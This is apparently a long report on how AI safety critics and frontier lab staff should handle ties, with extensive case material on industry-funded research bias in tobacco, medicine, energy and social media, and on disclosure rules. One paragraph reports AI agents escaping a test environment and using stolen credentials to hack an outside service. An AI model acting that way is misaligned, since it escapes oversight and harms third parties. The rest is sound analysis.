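# Norms for engagement between AI safety critics and frontier lab employees

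## Who the critics and the lab employees are, and what they want from each other

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. In this report, a critic is someone outside the labs who argues publicly that the labs are acting unsafely, whether that person wants reform, regulation or a halt. The two groups deal with each other constantly. They meet at conferences, argue on the same websites, and in some cases live together. Norms for engagement are the mostly unwritten rules for these dealings. They cover which ties a critic should declare, whether someone with lab shares should help judge a lab's safety, whether an outside group can take a lab's money, and whether a critic should be friends with lab staff.

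The norms matter because critics depend on the people they criticise. Labs keep their newest models and much of their reasoning private, so an outsider who wants to know whether a company is being careful often has to ask someone who works there. That gives the employee some influence over what the critic learns, and affection can increase that influence.

### The range of opinion on each side

Buck Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a non-profit that does technical safety research. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he sorts people who fear an AI catastrophe into "moderates" and "radicals", though he admits the labels are rough. Moderates look for easy precautions that a company might adopt and try to persuade its staff to adopt them. Radicals campaign for heavy restrictions on development; his examples are the protest group PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research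 Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000. The labels describe strategy, so a moderate can still have a harsh opinion of the companies. Shlegeris himself describes AI companies, including their well-meaning staff, as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world".

Campaigners differ among themselves too. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices because a brief PauseAI protest had struck him as too easy to ignore, as he told the AI news outlet Transformer for its article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*

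Lab employees are at least as mixed. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, and left in late 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gave a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future. He added that a wiser world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to pursue superintelligence given current knowledge, and many critics would agree. He took the job because he thought, though he wasn't certain, that he could do more good inside the company.

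Carlsmith also thought he worried substantially more about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) than the median person at Anthropic. Labs employ engineers, lawyers and salespeople who joined because the jobs are well paid and interesting. Some senior figures oppose the critics' programme. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, for example, is among the backers of Leading the Future, a network of political committees that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates with a "pro-AI agenda" and oppose the others. But concern extends well beyond the safety teams. OpenAI's chief scientist and 1,170 other lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), which asked for government help in building the means to control the speed of automated AI development. Critics therefore can't infer much about what someone believes from the fact that they work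 at a lab.

### Why the boundary is porous

The labs and their critics grew out of the same worry. Concern about safety was a stated motive for founding OpenAI; Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it too careless; and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said that safety largely motivated him. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 expert interviews from 2023 and early 2024, recounts this history and records some discomfort with it. Daniel Filan, a researcher who took part, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Five respondents thought the existence of the three labs was probably bad, and three complained that the safety community was too cosy with them. The sample was small and hand-picked, and these counts are minimums because the interviewer did not raise every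 theme with everyone.

The field is also small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that it had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, up from 400 in 2022. People in it meet each other repeatedly and often move between labs and outside groups. A founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, came from frontier labs. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI and later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MATS, a fellowship for new safety researchers, also brings the two groups together. It has taken 446 fellows in four years, and *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* advertises mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as from METR, Redwood and other outside groups, so a young critic may well have written a first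 paper with a lab employee's help.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reported that it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area who had no close friends or lovers in the same office or at a frontier lab. Its sources generally thought that people handled these ties in good faith. Lab staff and their critics conduct much of their professional argument on LessWrong, a discussion forum, and on its offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, where newcomers must earn the trust of existing members.

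A researcher can message a friend at a lab and get an answer the same day, while a stranger would first have to prove they were worth talking to. But friends tend to make the same mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions for a 2024 ethnography, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on their work to warn that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming a monoculture of ideas.

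### What each side can give the other

Employees have used models that the public has not seen. They know why a launch went ahead, and they can tell an outsider which proposal would fail for lack of staff or computing power. Shlegeris values the discipline these conversations impose on him as much as the facts he learns. Lab staff know enough to catch him bluffing, so he has to argue carefully, and when he asks a company for something specific, he can see whether it happens. He argues that campaigners who address the general public get much less of both kinds of feedback.

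In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to hack Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. No outsider could have done that work without the company's cooperation, which in practice means having employees answer questions.

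Critics offer lab employees a judgement independent of the company. Several experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the rigour or neutrality of industry research, even though the labs have data and talent that nobody else can match. A safety team with good results therefore benefits from having an outsider check them. Outside checks also help when the results are bad, because a manager may find those results harder to dismiss once an independent group has reproduced them.

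Critics also bring pressure that employees can use. An employee who wants a delay or a larger safety budget can point to the likely reaction outside the lab, though it is uncertain how well this works. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that he doubted ordinary employees could sway high-stakes decisions by pressing the leadership, though he thought empirical evidence might change the minds of Anthropic's leaders. If he is right, critics help employees more by giving them solid experimental results than by giving them petitions.

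### What each side fears

Critics fear that the labs will absorb them. One concern is that when respected safety researchers join a company or dine with its staff, onlookers may conclude that the company is safe. Activists call the deliberate use of safety work to create that impression "safetywashing". Carlsmith conceded the danger and published his reservations partly to limit it. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US, who came from environmental policy, told Transformer that climate campaigners had learned from Exxon not to trust industry or let it set the narrative. He also said that some safety people still wrongly sort the labs into good and bad.

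The other version concerns belief. Shlegeris agrees that moderates tend to become too friendly to the companies. Yudkowsky went further in a reply to Shlegeris's post, arguing that people who want to stay welcome in respectable company come to believe respectable things. He cited Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report for Open Philanthropy, which put the median date for human-level AI around 2050. Defenders of the post answered that one bad forecast does not cancel the advantages Shlegeris had listed. That is fair, but it does not rebut the mechanism Yudkowsky described, and evidence from other fields on how industry ties shift judgement is directly relevant to it.

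Even an independent critic may hear a filtered account. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its downsides. Critics who rely on lab contacts should allow for reassurance getting out more easily than bad news.

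Lab employees have their own complaints. Some who post on LessWrong find that a technical discussion turns into an indictment of their employer, or that readers mistake a personal remark for company policy. They write defensively because a hostile reader may quote the worst-sounding sentence on its own. Carlsmith expected that a lab job would change how people received his views on AI, regardless of the views' merits. Some critics have cut off social contact with employees. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, announced in *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye* that she would not be friends with anyone who worked for an AI lab, though staff could still come to her with damaging information or for help in leaving. Employees also have fears about their physical safety. In late 2025, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that an activist had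 allegedly made. Stop AI, the group linked to the activist, and PauseAI both responded by condemning violence.

Employees can also lose their jobs. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company told him it was because of the way he communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Chan reported that OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Whichever account is correct, the firings give other employees a reason to hesitate when an outside investigator calls.

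### Conflicts of interest and the rules for handling them

Other professions have names for these problems and for the usual remedies.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | A situation in which a secondary interest, such as pay or equity, could sway a judgement that should serve another purpose | A surveyor inspects a house for the buyer and earns a commission if the sale goes through |
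| Disclosure | A public statement of the ties that could sway a person's judgement | A restaurant reviewer tells readers that the chef is her cousin |
| Recusal | Stepping out of a particular decision because of a conflict while remaining a member of the body that takes it | A councillor leaves the room while the others vote on his brother's building permit |
| Exclusion | Barring people or organisations from a journal, meeting, body or social circle because of their industry tie | A school keeps publishers' staff off the committee that chooses its textbooks |
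| Firewall | An arrangement that stops a funder from influencing who gets money, what they study or what they publish | A newspaper gives its advertisers no say over its stories |
| Capture | The process by which a field or regulator comes to serve the industry it studies or oversees, through money, careers, access or shared outlook | Building inspectors who hope to work for the town's largest builder stop failing its houses |

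Someone whose position creates a conflict of interest may still judge fairly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), following the conflict rules of the research organisation RAND, disclosed that two of its authors had co-founded and held equity in Irregular, a firm that sells security testing to frontier labs, and that Irregular's researchers had helped design the study. This disclosure helps readers decide what to check most carefully, but it does not show that anything in the study is wrong.

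People are bad at noticing their own bias, which makes the distinction hard to apply in practice. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's announcement asked why he was comfortable taking Anthropic equity when his work might one day suggest that a model was unsafe to deploy. An Anthropic employee who also held equity replied that it barely affected their decisions, that they had argued internally for commercially costly measures without thinking about their equity, and that living in Berkeley or San Francisco probably distorted people's views far more. Another commenter pointed out that failing to notice an influence is weak evidence that it is absent. Both may be right, but introspection can't settle the matter. To detect bias, researchers have to compare many judgements by people with a tie against many by people without one.

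*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, and waiting periods for people who move between an auditor and the company it audits. But it also notes that many experts on frontier AI hold shares in the companies developing it. A rule that excluded all of them would exclude much of the available expertise.

Medicine, public health and climate science have faced this trade-off for much longer. Medical researchers need drug companies' money and trial data, public health bodies have had to decide whether to meet with tobacco firms, and climate negotiators still argue over whether oil companies should be present. Together these fields have tried every remedy in the table, and researchers have measured many of the results. The AI field has only a few years of experience and almost no such measurements. The comparison is imperfect, as Filan's remark about oil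 companies implies, because the founders of tobacco and oil firms did not come out of the movements that later opposed them.

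## How industry ties bias research and capture a field

Industry money can change what researchers in a field believe without anyone faking data. Sponsorship bias, the tendency of industry-funded studies to favour the sponsor in their results or conclusions, is one stage of a longer process. A company first forms a tie with a researcher through a gift, a grant or access to data. The researcher's questions and methods then shift to suit the company, and the company publicises the favourable results. Over time, careers come to depend on the tie and criticising the company puts them at risk, and by then the company may have captured the field.

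The evidence for these stages is uneven. Researchers have compared thousands of medical trials to measure the bias in published results. Motives are harder to observe, and much of what is known about them comes from the millions of internal documents that tobacco companies had to release after lawsuits in the United States, as Bero recounts in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*.

### Gifts and small favours

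A drug company's sales representative often starts by buying a doctor a meal and talking about a product while they eat. *Pharmaceutical industry-sponsored meals and physician prescribing patterns for medicare beneficiaries* (DeJong, Aguilar and colleagues, 2016) compared US records of industry payments with the prescriptions that 279,669 doctors wrote under Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers older people. It covered the most-prescribed brand-name drug in each of four classes. Meals made up 95% of the payments and cost less than $20 on average.

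Doctors who had accepted a single meal prescribed the promoted drug more than other doctors did. Their odds of choosing rosuvastatin over another statin (a type of cholesterol drug) were 18% higher, and their odds of choosing desvenlafaxine over similar antidepressants were more than twice as high. The increases for the two heart and blood pressure drugs fell in between. These differences are small in absolute terms. Desvenlafaxine accounted for only 0.6% of prescriptions in its class, and more than doubling those odds raises its share to roughly 1.3%. Across a whole country, though, the extra sales from a shift of that size would cover the cost of many meals.

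Doctors who accepted more meals, or more expensive ones, prescribed more of the promoted drug, but the data can't establish that the meals caused the prescriptions. DeJong and colleagues call the finding an association. Sales representatives choose whom to visit and may prefer doctors who already like the drug, and those doctors may also be more willing to sit through the talk. The same pattern would therefore appear if companies bought the most meals for doctors who already prescribed the drug heavily. Some of the prescriptions also came before the meals, because the payment records began in August 2013 while the prescribing records covered the whole year. A better test would follow the same doctors before and after their first meal and compare them with similar doctors who had not yet had one.

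Reciprocity, the feeling that a favour deserves a favour, is the usual explanation for how a cheap gift could influence someone. Geoffrey Supran, who studies the oil industry's influence, told Inside Climate News for *Fossil Fuel Funding Is 'Embedded' Across Academia* that his early contact with oil companies had been entirely positive. He became critical only after he began looking at their politics.

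*Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner 2024) quotes a 1978 manual in which industry advisers told companies facing regulation to hire leading experts as consultants or give them research grants. They warned companies not to be too blatant, because "the experts themselves must not recognize that they have lost their objectivity". This is good evidence of what the advisers hoped for, but not of how often the tactic succeeded.

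### The tobacco companies' research council

The tobacco industry went further and built its own funding body. On 15 December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, alarmed by two studies that linked smoking to lung cancer. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, they formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that John Hill, who ran the firm, had persuaded them that paying for science would serve them better than shunning it.

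The committee introduced itself to the public on 4 January 1954 with a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, which reached an estimated 43 million Americans (*TIRC Announced* reprints the text). The committee promised an advisory board of scientists with no interest in the cigarette business. It also hired a manager, Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of a foundation that the sugar industry set up in 1943 to fund research supporting the industry's position (*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*).

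Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* reports that the committee rarely supported work that might reveal a link between smoking and cancer, although respected researchers sat on its advisory board. In 1959, its scientific director listed heredity first among its research areas. By then the tobacco companies had moved publicity to a separate body, the Tobacco Institute, and left the committee, later known as the Council for Tobacco Research, to give out grants. SNAC's archive record for the *New York (State). Dept. of Law* attributes the split to the difficulty of running science and public relations in one organisation.

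Industry lawyers bypassed this apparent safeguard. From 1966, Bero writes, they directly made many of the council's funding decisions. Between 1972 and 1991 the council spent at least $14.6 million on "special projects", and lawyers helped to choose and design the projects and publicise the results. In a 1978 memo, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, a cigarette company, wrote that the council had begun as a public relations effort and that its special projects were partly a way to find scientists who could testify for the industry.

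The division of labour is clearer at a sister organisation, the Center for Indoor Air Research, which three tobacco companies had founded. Between 1989 and 1993 it gave $11.2 million to projects reviewed by outside scientists and $4.0 million to projects approved by a board of tobacco executives. Of the projects that scientists reviewed, 70% dealt with indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke, while almost two-thirds of the executives' projects dealt with second-hand smoke. So most of the money went through independent review, but the executives kept control of much of the research on the sensitive topic. Bero infers that the reviewed grants were meant to gain credibility and divert attention. The spending pattern alone does not prove this, but it fits the companies' private correspondence.

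*Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* reports that a legal settlement dissolved both research bodies in 1998, and that in 2006 a US court barred the companies from re-creating them. Philip Morris had already started a new external research programme in 2000, with a similar structure and several of the same advisers.

### How sponsors shift the question and the method

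A sponsor can benefit from research that is sound. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) use the term "industrial distraction" for funding that draws attention to other causes of a harm. For example, tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer, and they didn't need to fabricate findings because asbestos does cause lung cancer.

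Coca-Cola did something similar with obesity. In 2014 it gave $1.5 million to help start the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of academics who argued that people worried too much about what they ate and drank and too little about exercise. The network's website did not at first mention the company. After newspapers reported the funding in August 2015, public health researchers accused the network of playing down the role of sugary drinks. The University of Colorado returned $1 million to Coca-Cola, and the network closed before the end of the year. Exercise is good for people, and many of the academics had held their views for years. But if a soft drink company pays for a large share of the research on why people gain weight, the field will learn more about exercise than about soft drinks.

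Industry ties can also bias a study's methods, because every study involves choices that an outsider would struggle to call wrong. Tobacco companies wanted to show that non-smokers were exposed to little smoke at work. They funded the 16 Cities Study, which pooled measurements from workplaces with and without smoking restrictions, and this lowered the average. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* presented the same data differently and found significant exposure at work.

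Bak-Coleman and colleagues give a subtler example from Meta, which owns Facebook. When Meta's researchers reported that the platform improved well-being, they used a lenient statistical threshold, accepting results that would turn up by chance up to 10% of the time if there were no real effect. A later collaboration between Meta and academics tested whether leaving Facebook before the 2020 US election changed how people voted. It found a 2.6% fall in votes for Donald Trump, with a raw p-value of 0.015, which would have easily passed the lenient test. After correcting for the number of outcomes tested, the researchers got a p-value of 0.076 and treated the result as not significant. This correction is good practice when a study tests many outcomes, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that Meta's research on benefits was not held to the same standard.

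A company can bias research without changing any researcher's mind, by funding scientists who already favour convenient methods and not interfering in their work. Philosophers of science call this "industrial selection". Suppose ten laboratories each publish one paper a year on a drug, and five of them use a method that tends to make it look safe. If the manufacturer's grants let those five publish twice as much, two-thirds of the new papers will favour the drug, up from half, even though all ten laboratories are as honest as before. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that something like this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeat. Manufacturers funded scientists whose methods tended to make the drugs look safe and effective, and those scientists often became prominent.

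Because funders choose which scientists to support, it is hard to judge individuals. A scientist who says "the money did not change my views" may be right, and the money may still have changed the field.

### Measuring sponsorship bias

The best measurements of industry bias come from medicine, where most trials declare their funding and researchers can group them by it. The standard review is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues, published by Cochrane, an organisation that assembles and grades medical evidence. It pooled 75 papers, which together compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The review's searches ended in 2015, and a later journal version with the same title, by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, used the same searches.

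The main figure is a risk ratio of 1.34 for favourable conclusions, which means that sponsored studies reach them 1.34 times as often as independent studies. If 50 of every 100 independent studies reach a conclusion that favours a product, about 67 of every 100 sponsored studies do. The table applies the same arithmetic to the review's other results. The brackets contain the 95% confidence interval, which shows how far chance alone could have moved the estimate.

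| Outcome | Risk ratio, sponsored against independent | Sponsored studies per 100, if 50 per 100 independent studies show it | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusion favours the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 67 | 29 |
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 64 | 25 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 69 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 63 | 13 |
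| Conclusion agrees with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 42 | 6 |

The estimate for harms is too imprecise to be useful. The reviewers graded the evidence as moderate on effectiveness and low on conclusions, so the 67 is a rough figure.

Newer data show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those with mixed funding. These trials are unusual, though, because doctors tend to cite successful treatments, and the comparison leaves out trials with no industry funding.

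Industry scientists can reasonably reply that companies can afford large, careful trials. Cochrane found that sponsored studies did better than independent ones on blinding (keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received the real treatment) and found no difference on the other standard checks. Another innocent explanation for sponsored trials succeeding more often is that a company usually pays for a big trial only after smaller ones have gone well.

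I find this reply persuasive about the results but much less so about the conclusions.

If companies tend to test drugs that are likely to work, that would explain why sponsored trials succeed, but not why their conclusions match their own results less often than those of independent studies. Good scores on the standard checks do not rule out bias either, because those checks cover how a team ran its study, and a company can gain its advantage earlier, by choosing the research question or the rival drug to test against.

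The same pattern is starker in tobacco research. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking for a 1998 study. Of the factors they checked, which included an article's quality, peer review, topic and year of publication, only the author's ties to the tobacco industry predicted its conclusion. Authors with such ties had about 88 times the odds of concluding that passive smoking is harmless. If 10% of independent reviews had found it harmless, that odds ratio would put the figure for industry-linked reviews at about 91%. The sample was small and the odds ratio could be as low as 16, which would still put the figure at about 65%.

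Bero also co-wrote the Cochrane review, so these sources are not wholly independent. The tobacco study also doesn't show that money changed anyone's opinion, since the companies could have recruited reviewers who already doubted the danger. The reviews would have been equally misleading to policymakers in that case.

Companies also influence which results people hear about. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970 and decided which of its findings to release. The laboratory published a study suggesting a link between lung cancer and green tea, but not its evidence that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette is more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The industry and its affiliates also paid for six of the 11 symposia on passive smoking whose proceedings appeared between 1965 and 1993. None of the 11 was peer-reviewed. Of the articles from all 11, 46% agreed with the industry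 that tobacco was not harmful, compared with 20% of a sample of journal articles. The industry later cited symposium papers to regulators as if they were ordinary science.

### Fossil fuel money and university energy centres

The effect of industry funding is harder to measure at universities, because a donor may support a whole centre without paying for any particular study. *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, written by Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp for Springer Nature Communities, describes their 2022 attempt to measure it. They used a program called VADER to score the tone of more than a million sentences in reports from 26 energy centres in the United States, Britain and Canada. Centres with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote about natural gas more positively than about renewables, and as positively as the gas industry's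 own trade groups did. Centres less dependent on this money wrote more positively about solar and hydro power than about gas.

Bordoff and Heal (2025), two Columbia University academics, challenge the study in *Comments on Almond et al*. Columbia houses one of the centres the study classed as fossil-funded, and Almond teaches there too. Bordoff and Heal point out that VADER scores the tone of a whole sentence and does not identify what the tone is directed at. For example, it gives a high score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." They took 1,556 sentences about gas from the Columbia centre's reports and used ChatGPT to rate the attitude to gas in each. VADER had rated 68% of them positive, while ChatGPT rated 24% positive and most of the rest neutral. About a third of the 1,556 were scraps of tables, footnotes and page headers rather than sentences.

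These faults are serious, but they would affect every centre. They would be more likely to blur a difference between centres than to create one, unless the centres produced different kinds of text. Bordoff and Heal argue that they did. The Columbia centre writes about gas markets and pipelines as well as climate change, while many of the comparison centres concentrate on climate and sustainability, so they would discuss gas differently whoever funded them. Bordoff and Heal also note that the centres with less fossil-fuel funding were more favourable towards oil, the opposite of what one would expect if donors were buying praise.

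Almond, Du and Papp also found that reports and tweets from fossil-funded centres were more positive when they mentioned companies that funded the centres, which is harder to attribute to subject matter. Even so, a tweet thanking a donor for speaking at an event might count as praise. Bordoff and Heal (2025), in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al*, say that Almond, Du and Papp acknowledge having no causal evidence. The obvious next step would be to compare each centre's reports before and after a large donation, but many centres publish nothing about their donors, and the dates and amounts of donations are even harder to find.

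### Careers and the cost of criticism

The later stages of capture are the least well measured. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which funding leads to publications, publications lead to promotion, and promoted scientists become the editors and reviewers who judge everyone else. Access to data can play the same role as funding. Two academics with existing ties to Meta led the outside team for the 2020 election studies. They could recruit only people who had taken part in an earlier Meta project, and Meta had to approve every experimental design. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission". Researchers on such a team get data that their rivals cannot, and editors at leading journals like large datasets. This plausibly helps the researchers' careers, but a few examples can't show by how much.

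The harm done to critics is easier to document. Tobacco companies attacked researchers' integrity, sued to obtain their data, and paid consultants around the world to dispute their findings. Landman and Glantz (2009) describe how Philip Morris used a "sand in the gears" strategy to delay the US government's assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years. Glantz was one of the scientists whose work the industry tried to discredit, so he writes partly from experience.

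Technology companies can also discourage research through fees and lawsuits. X sent some researchers notices telling them to delete the data they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. It also sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which had used data gathered from the site to report a rise in hate speech. A researcher who sees this happen to a colleague may choose a safer topic, and that decision does not appear in the published record.

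### Industry's weight in AI research

AI companies have a larger role in their field than drug companies have in medicine, because they build most of the systems that researchers want to study. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that nearly 90% of notable AI models released in 2024 came from industry, up from 60% the year before. Universities were still the largest source of highly cited papers. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who took industry jobs also rose, from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023.

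These figures cover AI as a whole. Within AI safety, we can't estimate how often people move between labs and outside groups from a handful of careers, and a head count of the field doesn't measure how much published safety research relies on a lab's money, models or permission.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while the US government spent $267 million on grants to study misinformation over the four years of the Biden administration. The two sums are not directly comparable, because most of Meta's budget goes on building products, but Meta could match the government's four-year total with about 0.6% of its 2024 R&D budget.

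Their paper is mainly about social media. It argues from cases and doesn't estimate how much industry ties bias the field's conclusions. The cases illustrate several of the earlier stages. Meta employees gave the US Congress documents to support their allegation that the company had suppressed research on risks to children using its virtual reality products. Meta said that any deletions were meant to protect minors' privacy. Academics with company funding often don't disclose it in their papers. The paper offers less on AI, where its main example is Timnit Gebru. It describes her as fired by Google after she refused to retract a paper on the problems of large language models. Google said that she had resigned.

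The paper still rejects a complete separation between universities and industry, because companies hold unique data and can put good research into practice. Likewise, a frontier lab's safety team can study an unreleased model with more computing power than any university could afford, and its work may be excellent. But if labs vet unflattering claims more strictly than flattering ones, as the former OpenAI employees said, each published paper could be accurate and the published work as a whole still too reassuring, because the public would not see what was left out.

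Nobody can yet give a figure like Cochrane's 1.34 for AI safety, partly because it is hard to decide what counts as a favourable result. A drug company wants its drug to work, but a lab that reports dangerous behaviour in its own model may lose customers or may impress them with its honesty and the model's power. One of Cochrane's measures avoids this problem because it covers only whether a paper's conclusion agrees with its own results. Researchers could hide the authors' names, have independent readers score a few hundred safety papers this way, and compare the scores of papers by lab employees and grant-holders with the rest.

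## Disclosure of ties: the rules, the compliance and the effects

Readers can allow for sponsorship bias only if they know who paid for a piece of work. Disclosure is the mildest remedy in use because it prohibits nothing. The stricter remedies depend on it, since a committee can't ask a member to sit out a vote over shares it doesn't know she owns.

### How a disclosure rule works

A disclosure rule has to specify who must declare ties, which ties count, how far back the declaration goes, who receives it and who checks it. In medicine, researchers report their own ties to journals, while drug and device companies in the United States report to the government on the doctors they pay.

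The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes the standard disclosure form for journals. Under its *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, authors declare their ties when they submit a paper, reviewers must tell the editor about anything that could bias them, and editors should step aside from decisions in which they have an interest.

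On ICMJE's *Disclosure Form* (2021), authors list all support for the work itself, however long it took, and other related ties from the previous 36 months. ACNR's *Author Disclosure*, a neurology journal's copy of the form, defines a related tie as one with any outside party, commercial or not, whose interests the article may affect. Authors who are unsure whether to list something should list it. The ICMJE form covers shares, gifts and leadership roles in advocacy groups, "paid or unpaid", so a volunteer who leads a campaign group must declare that role. The original form, announced in *Uniform format for disclosure of competing interests in ICMJE journals* (2009), also covered the finances of spouses and young children.

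The published article should also describe the sponsor's role in the design, analysis and writing, and state whether the sponsor restricted publication and whether the authors had access to the data. Those details would be valuable in AI, where a lab may both supply the model for a study and vet the draft.

Disclosures are hard to check. ICMJE treats deliberate omission as misconduct, but under its *Disclosure of Interest* (2021), authors send the completed form to the journal, not to ICMJE, so there is no central collection of forms to search. An editor who receives a blank form has to take it largely on trust.

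Open Payments, the American database, moves the duty to disclose from the person who receives the money to the company that pays it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a government agency, runs the database. According to CMS's *Open Payments Program Year 2025* (2026), makers and distributors of drugs and medical devices must report what they give to doctors, some other clinicians such as nurse practitioners, and teaching hospitals. They must also report any stake that a doctor or a doctor's immediate family holds in the company.

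The reporting threshold is low enough that a modest lunch can end up in a federal database. According to CMS's *Data Collection*, companies must report any single payment of $13.82 or more in 2026, and smaller payments once a recipient's total for the year passes $138.13.

Companies collect the data over a calendar year and submit them by the end of March. Recipients then have 45 days to dispute an entry, and companies have 15 more to correct it before CMS publishes the data by 30 June. CMS's *Open Payments* says the agency does not settle disputes or comment on which payments are improper.

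The database has 17.07 million records for 2025, worth $14.67 billion. The 2024 total was $13.18 billion, according to CMS's *Open Payments FY 2025 Report to Congress*. PALTmed's *CMS Publishes Program Year 2025 Open Payments Data* breaks the 2025 total down into $9.50 billion for research, $3.92 billion for general payments such as meals, travel and fees, and $1.25 billion in ownership stakes. The recipients included 667,898 doctors. The database does not cover doctors who practise abroad, and companies can delay publication of payments for research on new products.

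### How many people comply

Because the companies supply the data, researchers can use Open Payments to test what doctors declare about themselves. The results vary widely.

*Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* checked speakers' declarations at the 2023 and 2024 meetings of an American surgical society. *Extent, transparency and impact of industry funding for pelvic mesh research* did the same for American doctors who had written studies of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant. *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Propensity Score-Matched Studies Evaluating Biologics and Biosimilars* looked at researchers who had written studies of drugs for inflammatory bowel disease.

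| Research audited | Authors with ties, as the audit defined them | Of these, declared none of their ties |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical society meetings | 165 | 82 (50%) |
| Pelvic mesh studies | 149 | 121 (81%) |
| Bowel disease drug studies | 116 | 15 (13%) |

The results vary partly because the audits counted different ties. The pelvic mesh audit counted anyone who had received more than $100 in total over three years, and the largest group was authors with undeclared payments of $100 to $1,000. Some of them may have forgotten small payments, such as a few dinners. The surgical audit counted only ties it classed as significant, and the bowel disease audit counted only those relevant to the paper. An audit also can't show whether an author hid a payment, forgot it or thought it unrelated.

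Forgetfulness is a poor explanation for failing to declare larger payments. In *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting*, 37 of the 73 authors with significant ties had not declared them, and the median payment was about $30,400 in both groups.

Compliance rates also depend on which authors are counted. The audit of the 2023 and 2024 surgical meetings reported that 88% of authors had disclosed appropriately, but that figure includes 477 who had declared nothing and had nothing significant to declare. Among authors who did have significant ties, half complied. Of the surgeons with significant ties who disclosed something, about 45% left out at least one company that had paid them.

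Journal editors, like authors, can have ties to industry. About 54% of the editorial board members of leading neurosurgery journals received industry payments over six years, according to *Health Care Industry Payments to Editorial Board Members of Major Neurosurgery Journals*. Whether the payments affected any editorial decision is unknown.

### The audit of social media research

Fields outside medicine have no equivalent of Open Payments, so an auditor has to reconstruct ties from publicly available evidence. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) did this for a field where, as in AI safety, the companies under study control most of the data.

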